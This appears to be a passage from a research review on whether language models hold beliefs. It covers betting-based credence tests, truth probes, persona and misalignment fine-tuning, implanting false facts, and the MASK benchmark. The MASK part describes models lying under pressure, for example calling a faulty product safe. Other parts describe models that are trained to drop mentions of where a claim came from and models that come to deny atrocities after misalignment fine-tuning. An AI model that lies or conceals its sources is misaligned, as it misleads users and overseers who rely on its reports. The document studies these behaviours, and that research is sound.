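Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for bets, rules and costs. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 2$, a model whose credence is 0.6 should have about a 90% chance of accepting the bet that wins 2 or loses 1. If it reversed the odds and used a threshold of 2/3, that chance would be 36%.

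This formula still predicted the best models' decisions in a new domain and with new phrasing. It did worse for weaker models, probably in part because they don't use the thresholds in their instructions.

When the researchers estimated those thresholds directly, they found that weaker models used different thresholds for the three equivalent forms and often required a higher credence to accept a bet than to follow a rule. These framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder don't call the effects irrational, since a higher threshold for bets could reflect risk aversion.

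A model that states a credence of 60% and refuses the bet may therefore still have a stable credence. If it always requires a credence of 65% to accept a bet at these odds, someone who has learned this can predict which bets it will take. Without knowing this threshold, they can't predict its decision from the stated 60% and the odds.

For capable models, a single stated probability was nearly as informative as all the other answers together. In the best models, the stated probability alone retained over 90% of the full set of answers' above-chance accuracy in ranking pairs, and in weak models it retained much less. For example, if the full set ranks pairs correctly 90% of the time and the stated probability does so 87% of the time, the stated probability retains 37 of the 40 percentage points above chance, or 93%.

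This looks more favourable than the betting results from Pal and colleagues, but the tests differ. The earlier study used older models, which had to answer questions about the future from their own knowledge and compare their credence with a market price. Smolin and Wilder put the facts of the case into every prompt. Their thresholds were all 1/3 or lower, so these results don't show how well the models would handle a bet that requires a credence of 0.8.

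### One set of weights, several conclusions

The 16 prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, so a model could reach a different conclusion about the same patient each time. In Smolin and Wilder's branching test, about half of the variation in a model's probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning it had just written. The test covered 30 cases per domain and two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

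Suppose two instances of the same model reason about a 70-year-old patient. One emphasises his age and gives probabilities around 0.3, while the other emphasises his normal blood pressure and gives probabilities around 0.15. The instances have the same weights but now have different credences, and they may make different choices about screening him.

A further experiment confirmed that the choices differ too. The researchers continued each piece of reasoning with all 16 prompts and again used some answers to predict the others. Answers from the same piece of reasoning were better predictors, sometimes much better, than answers from a different one, but both were useful. We can therefore better predict what an instance will do if we know both what the model usually concludes about such a case and what this instance has concluded so far. This favours attributing at least some beliefs to the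 instance, although the tendency that instances share also needs an explanation.

Some of the gap between a model's forecasts and its bets may arise because the model forecasts in one conversation and bets in another, where it reasons its way to a different credence before betting. Experimenters could reduce this problem by having the model reason once, then asking for the forecast and the bet in separate copies of that conversation so that neither answer influences the other.

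### Prediction without belief

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that the models believe anything. A sceptic might argue that $z$ describes the case rather than the model. An older patient with diabetes is more likely to have kidney disease, and any competent method will rank that patient higher, whether it produces a number or a decision, so a simple risk calculator would pass many of these tests.

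The branching test partly answers this. The facts of the case were identical in every branch, yet an instance's answers predicted its own later choices better than another instance's answers did. The hidden credence must therefore include something specific to the instance. The sceptic can reply that this is just the reasoning in the instance's context, which influences what it writes later.

In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder agrees that being predictable isn't enough for a system to have beliefs. Like Dennett, he also requires that we can predict it by treating it as at least roughly rational. This doesn't rule out the risk calculator if it's connected to a sensible rule for screening patients. But as with a watch, the mechanism explains the calculator's choices just as well. Nobody has an equally simple alternative explanation for a large language model's choices.

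The tests also cover a narrow range of decisions. Each unknown had only two possible values, so one number was enough to describe the model's credence. If exactly one of three suspects were a werewolf, describing the model's credence would take two numbers. And each case involved a single choice, with no chance to gather more information first.

A model's credence can become less accurate during a long task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that several leading models became more overconfident about succeeding as they progressed through a multi-step task. A probability stated at the start would then be a poor guide to whether such a model will stop and ask for help halfway through, because that decision may depend on a later credence that the model was not asked to state.

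## Whether internal representations change with the answers

If a model says that the Earth moves and then denies it while playing Aristotle, its belief may have changed, or it may only be speaking differently. Its later behaviour can help distinguish these possibilities, but may be part of the same performance. Researchers therefore also check whether the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token, still represent "the Earth moves" as true.

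### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers collect sentences they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom". They run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token, which has received information from the whole sentence.

In the simplest version, the probe turns the recorded numbers $h$ into a score between 0 and 1:

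$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until true sentences score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score depends on how far a sentence's activations lie along it. The probe takes only these activations as input, not the sentence itself, and training it doesn't change the model.

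Another method needs no labels. It uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and looks for scores $p^+$ and $p^-$ that sum to 1 but differ from each other, by minimising the average of

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. But a probe could get the same low loss by giving 0.9 to whichever sentence contains "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that their probes consistently did something like this, despite a step in the method designed to prevent it.

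### What else a probe might measure

Probes trained with labels also had trouble with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann trained them on the 33-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, and the probes classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions of such statements, accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would have scored about 18%. Adding the original statements and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

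More varied training data would probably help, but they argue that a probe trained on settled questions could still track what is widely believed rather than what is true. A probe might even track whether a particular person would accept a sentence. Its readings would then change whenever the model took on a new character, even if the model's own beliefs stayed the same.

A probe that predicts the truth perfectly could still be wrong about the model's credences. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them, and he buys shares according to his own bad predictions. Probes are trained to be right about the world, so a probe may reverse or recombine the model's representations in the same way. Researchers therefore also need evidence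 that the model uses the representation the probe detects.

Later work has answered some of these objections. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark wrote simpler, less ambiguous sentences and found that probes trained on one set worked well on the others. Pushing a model's activations along the probe's direction also made the model more likely to call a false statement true.

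Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether the truth probe just measures what a particular person would believe. They trained a second probe to separate falsehoods that a historical figure would have accepted from those the figure would have rejected. The second probe was right 95% of the time, but its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's, so the truth probe doesn't just measure what the figure would endorse. The researchers accept that the truth probe may still track how coherent a sentence is, or how likely it is to appear in text.

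### What comes before the sentence

Someone who learns that four children in a photograph are playing in water should become more confident that the children are wet. A probe reading that never changed with earlier sentences would therefore be a poor measure of belief. The reading should rise after a supporting sentence, fall after a contradicting one, and stay the same after an irrelevant one.

Schouten and colleagues tested this on four fairly small open models, using picture descriptions and school science questions. For one probe on Llama 2 7B, the average reading for answers to the science questions was 0.50 with no earlier statements, 0.78 after supporting statements and 0.24 after contradicting ones. The readings changed even though the researchers had trained this probe only on answers without earlier statements.

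But irrelevant statements shifted the probe's reading about 0.9 times as much as relevant ones, and strings of random characters shifted it slightly more than relevant ones did. When the researchers trained the probe on examples that included earlier statements, these ratios fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. A changed reading is therefore weak evidence that the model has revised a belief in response to relevant information. The results in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) are somewhat better. Relevant context changed the representations more than random context did in most cases, although the paper made that comparison at only one layer.

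The meaning of "true" is also unclear when the context makes claims. Suppose the text says that "December is during the winter for New York" is incorrect. A model that accepts this should become less confident that New York's shortest day is in December, while a model that relies on its own knowledge should ignore it. Schouten and colleagues compared two versions of the model OLMo and found that training it to follow instructions made the readings in later layers depend more on whether the text affirmed or denied a statement. They suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even assertions that conflict with its own assessment.

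A high reading could therefore mean "true according to this text" rather than "true", for example when a model is continuing posts from a flat-Earth forum.

Schouten and colleagues also tested whether these directions affect the model's inferences. In Llama 2 13B, they pushed the representations of true-sounding statements towards "false". The readings for conclusions that followed from those statements fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the readings for conclusions that contradicted the statements rose. This partly answers the objection about the uncle, because the model does use the representation. But they measured the effect with the same direction they had pushed along, and did not check whether the model's answers changed.

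### Fifteen characters from the past

Sturgeon and colleagues used probes to test whether what a model represents as true changes when it plays a character. Their 15 historical personas were ten named figures, such as Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they wrote 120 "era-believed" falsehoods, which the persona would probably have accepted, and 120 "era-false" ones on similar topics, which the persona would have rejected. One era-believed falsehood for Darwin was that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Both groups are false today, so a general tendency to rate falsehoods higher would affect them equally.

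They compared five ways of changing a model:

- A system prompt described the character.
- Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life appeared in the context, without naming the character.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice.
- Character training used a written account of the character's worldview, answers that followed it, and the character's descriptions of itself.
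- Misalignment fine-tuning trained the model on bad medical advice, which made it express harmful views on unrelated subjects, as training on insecure code had done in earlier work.

They rescaled the probe readings so that ordinary false sentences averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1. They also inserted each false claim into the conversation as the model's own statement, then either challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for the three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B.

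| Training | Reported rise in probe reading | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Misalignment fine-tuning | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows cover falsehoods that people of the era believed. In the last row, the probe reading covers only falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, while the behaviour result covers a broader set of false claims.

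After persona fine-tuning, the model gave its identity in character 98.4% of the time, but its reading for false claims that people in the persona's era believed was only 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims the persona would have accepted. Training had raised the 0.43 reading by only 0.05, so most of it was present before training, perhaps because superseded theories sound more plausible than ordinary falsehoods. When challenged, the model often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character; a simulated Darwin, for example, might give up his belief in the aether.

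Character training had a deeper effect. The model became much more likely to defend and use the character's false beliefs. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, and its readings fell for truths that the character's era rejected.

The probe numbers are less comparable than the table suggests. The paper calls the 0.124 a rise in one place but elsewhere describes it as a gap between era-believed and era-false statements at layer 30. At layer 56, that gap was 0.201. The layer 56 result deserves more weight because, in chat format, the original model's probe could not separate true from false sentences at layers 24 to 30 but separated them well at layer 56. Persona fine-tuning had no clear effect on the same measure at layer 56, so the two kinds of training still differ when compared this way.

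The size of the change from character training is also uncertain. Training can rotate the direction that best separates true from false sentences, so Sturgeon and colleagues retrained the probe on each new model. With the original probe, the gap at layer 56 was only about 0.04. When they kept the original direction but rescaled the readings for the new model, the gap was 0.39. The gap was positive with all three methods, which is good evidence that something changed, but the estimates of how much vary widely.

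After misalignment fine-tuning, readings rose even more with the original probe than with the retrained one, while readings for simple factual falsehoods, such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", rose by only about 0.01. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference from role-play. When the researchers trained one model on about 7,000 answers as the mathematician Ada Lovelace and another on the same amount of bad medical advice, the readings rose by 0.17 for the Lovelace model and 0.44 for the medical one.

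They suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, whereas misalignment fine-tuning partly reshapes the model's worldview. Under the persona selection model, both would select a character. The results might then mean that probe readings follow the Assistant's own character more closely than they follow a role it plays.

### The effect of a prompt alone

With only a system prompt, the raw readings at layer 30 fell for every kind of sentence, including true ones. They fell about half as much for falsehoods that people in the character's era believed as for falsehoods those people would have rejected. This difference appeared for all 15 personas and also at layer 56. But the readings for the character's false beliefs were still not close to those for truths.

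Much of this effect may come from context that has little to do with the character. On Llama, the protection gap was 0.88 on the probe's raw scale after 32 facts about the persona's life. It was 0.67, roughly three-quarters as large, after facts about other personas, and about 0.35 after neutral encyclopedia facts. But on the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the persona itself produced a positive gap.

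This looks much like the sensitivity to irrelevant sentences that Schouten and colleagues found, which is a reason for caution about small changes in probe readings. The prompts did not make the character's falsehoods appear true, so that result is more informative than the small shift they did produce.

### When behaviour and probes disagree

Judged by behaviour alone, character training and misalignment fine-tuning seem to have produced beliefs of similar strength. Probe readings suggest a smaller change for character training, though they were taken on different sentences. The mismatch between behaviour and probe readings is clearer within the misalignment results. The models defended false claims and reasoned from them at high rates in all 13 categories tested, including simple factual ones where the probe readings had hardly changed. Across categories, the rise in the probe reading did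 not reliably predict how often a model defended its claims.

Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this behaviour as a general rigidity about what the model has already said. But rigidity can't fully explain it, because the misaligned Llama defended 56% of the false claims it had made and only 35% of the true ones.

The challenge "Many experts disagree" is an imperfect test of belief because it is some evidence against a claim. Even the persona-trained models defended only 64.9% of claims that were both true and acceptable to the persona. Comparing rates between kinds of claims is more useful than any single rate. The persona-trained models defended 14.2% of era-believed falsehoods but only 0.5% of era-false ones.

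For individual statements, the two measures did agree to some extent. A persona-trained model defended an era-believed falsehood about 7% of the time when its probe reading was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above. The correlation was positive for 14 of the 15 personas, but weak on average (0.21). Because these readings came from layer 30, the relevant property may have been truth or something else that makes a claim easier to defend.

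### Facts implanted on purpose

Researchers can also try to make a model believe something false, rather than ask it to play a role. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of doing this, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, using 24 false facts that ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The first method was a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second was a direct edit to the weights that store a fact. The third was training on 40,000 invented documents that took the false fact for granted, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

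They then tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it maintained the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for known truths. For the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

Both the prompted models and the document-trained models used most of their false facts in such tasks, while direct editing usually failed. Prompted models often gave up a false fact when a second model argued against it for four turns, or when they were told that they had learned something false and should reason from first principles. Document-trained models usually kept the fact under the same challenges, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. Longer reasoning made little difference in a test of six facts on another model.

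The gravity claim produced a clear case of context-dependent belief. A model trained on it used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find errors in a text. In the terms of Elga and Rayo's access tables, the model had access to the false law for solving problems and to the true one for finding errors.

Ordinary truth probes did not distinguish prompting from document training. After either one, they classified the implanted claim as true and the correct claim as false for most facts. Since the prompted models soon abandoned many of these claims, a probe classifying a claim as true is poor evidence of a lasting belief.

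In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained a probe specifically to tell false statements from true ones, testing it each time on a topic it hadn't seen. It caught most of the implanted falsehoods. But after document training, it missed every falsehood about events later than the model's original training data, and three of the five about earlier events. Even when the probe catches a falsehood, the model may not disbelieve it, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

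These results seem to conflict with those of Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that prompts hardly changed what Llama represented as true. But their prompts described someone who would have believed a claim, while the prompts here argued that the claim was true. A reader who trusts the text should become more confident in the claim after reading the argument, but not after reading the description. Both results therefore fit a model that distinguishes what a text asserts from what a character thinks, though the two studies also used different facts and scored them differently.

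### A belief that comes and goes with the prompt

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model to take on beliefs from its context. They placed a false fact inside a special tag at the start of each training example, followed by a document that assumed the fact. After training Qwen3-8B on many facts, they put a new one in the tag and asked questions that depended on it.

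A response counted as showing belief only if it acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions about new facts, the share of such responses rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model often acted on a fact but said where it had found it, so part of this rise may have come from the model no longer mentioning its source. The beliefs also held up less well under repeated challenge than those from training on documents about a single fact.

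Sutradhar and Roger translated the model's middle-layer activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms were common when the original model processed a false fact in the tag. After training, they were about as rare for false facts in the tag as for true facts. The researchers had chosen a training setting that left the model's belief in a fact unchanged when the tag was absent. So by these measures, a single set of weights can apparently support a false belief in one context and not in another.

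They then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. This improved some behavioural results, but they warn that training against a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust. The model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tag.

### Answers under pressure

A model may also change its answer because the context gives it a reason to please or mislead someone. Richard Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark, released in 2025, to detect this. They first ask a model about a fact in several neutral ways and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then ask in a situation that puts pressure on the model to say something else. For example, a prompt might make the model a press officer for a company with a faulty product, and a journalist might ask whether the product is safe. If the model contradicts its neutral answer, they count this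 as a lie. If the neutral answers disagree with each other, the model has no settled belief to contradict.

This separates honesty from accuracy. A model that sincerely gives the wrong date for a battle is inaccurate but honest, while one that knows the right date but gives another under pressure is dishonest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that leading models of the time often contradicted their neutral answers.

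The weakness is in treating the neutral answer as what the model still believes under pressure. As Sturgeon and colleagues report, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued later in 2025 that a prompt can genuinely change a model's beliefs, so a model that contradicts itself across contexts may not be lying. This is easy to see when the pressure comes from a user's opinion. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in a claim, and a user who is right 80% of the time on such questions says that the claim is false. The odds should move from 7 to 3 in favour to

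$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx 0.58,$$

which is a credence of about 0.37. The model should now give the opposite answer, and doing so would be honest. If the model already knew the answer with near certainty, or the user was only guessing, the same reversal would be much harder to defend.

The press officer case is different, because an instruction to defend a product is hardly evidence that the product is safe. Lying is a more natural explanation there. But a prompt about an invented company also sets up a fictional world, and the model may treat its answer as a line in a story. The neutral answer has a context too, since it is normally given by the Assistant.

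Comparing a truth probe's readings in both contexts could help explain why a model's answer changes. If the answer changes but the reading doesn't, the model is probably lying or playing a part. If both change, the model's belief may have changed, or the model may be tracking what is true according to the prompt. Sturgeon and colleagues think the partial shifts under the personas leave a model in a state that is neither straightforwardly honest nor deceptive.

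An experimenter could remove the pressure without starting a new conversation, for example by telling the press officer that the interview is over and then asking for help deciding whether to let a child use the product. A model that had been lying or acting should advise against it. If the model still recommends the product and the probe reading remains high, a changed belief is the better explanation.
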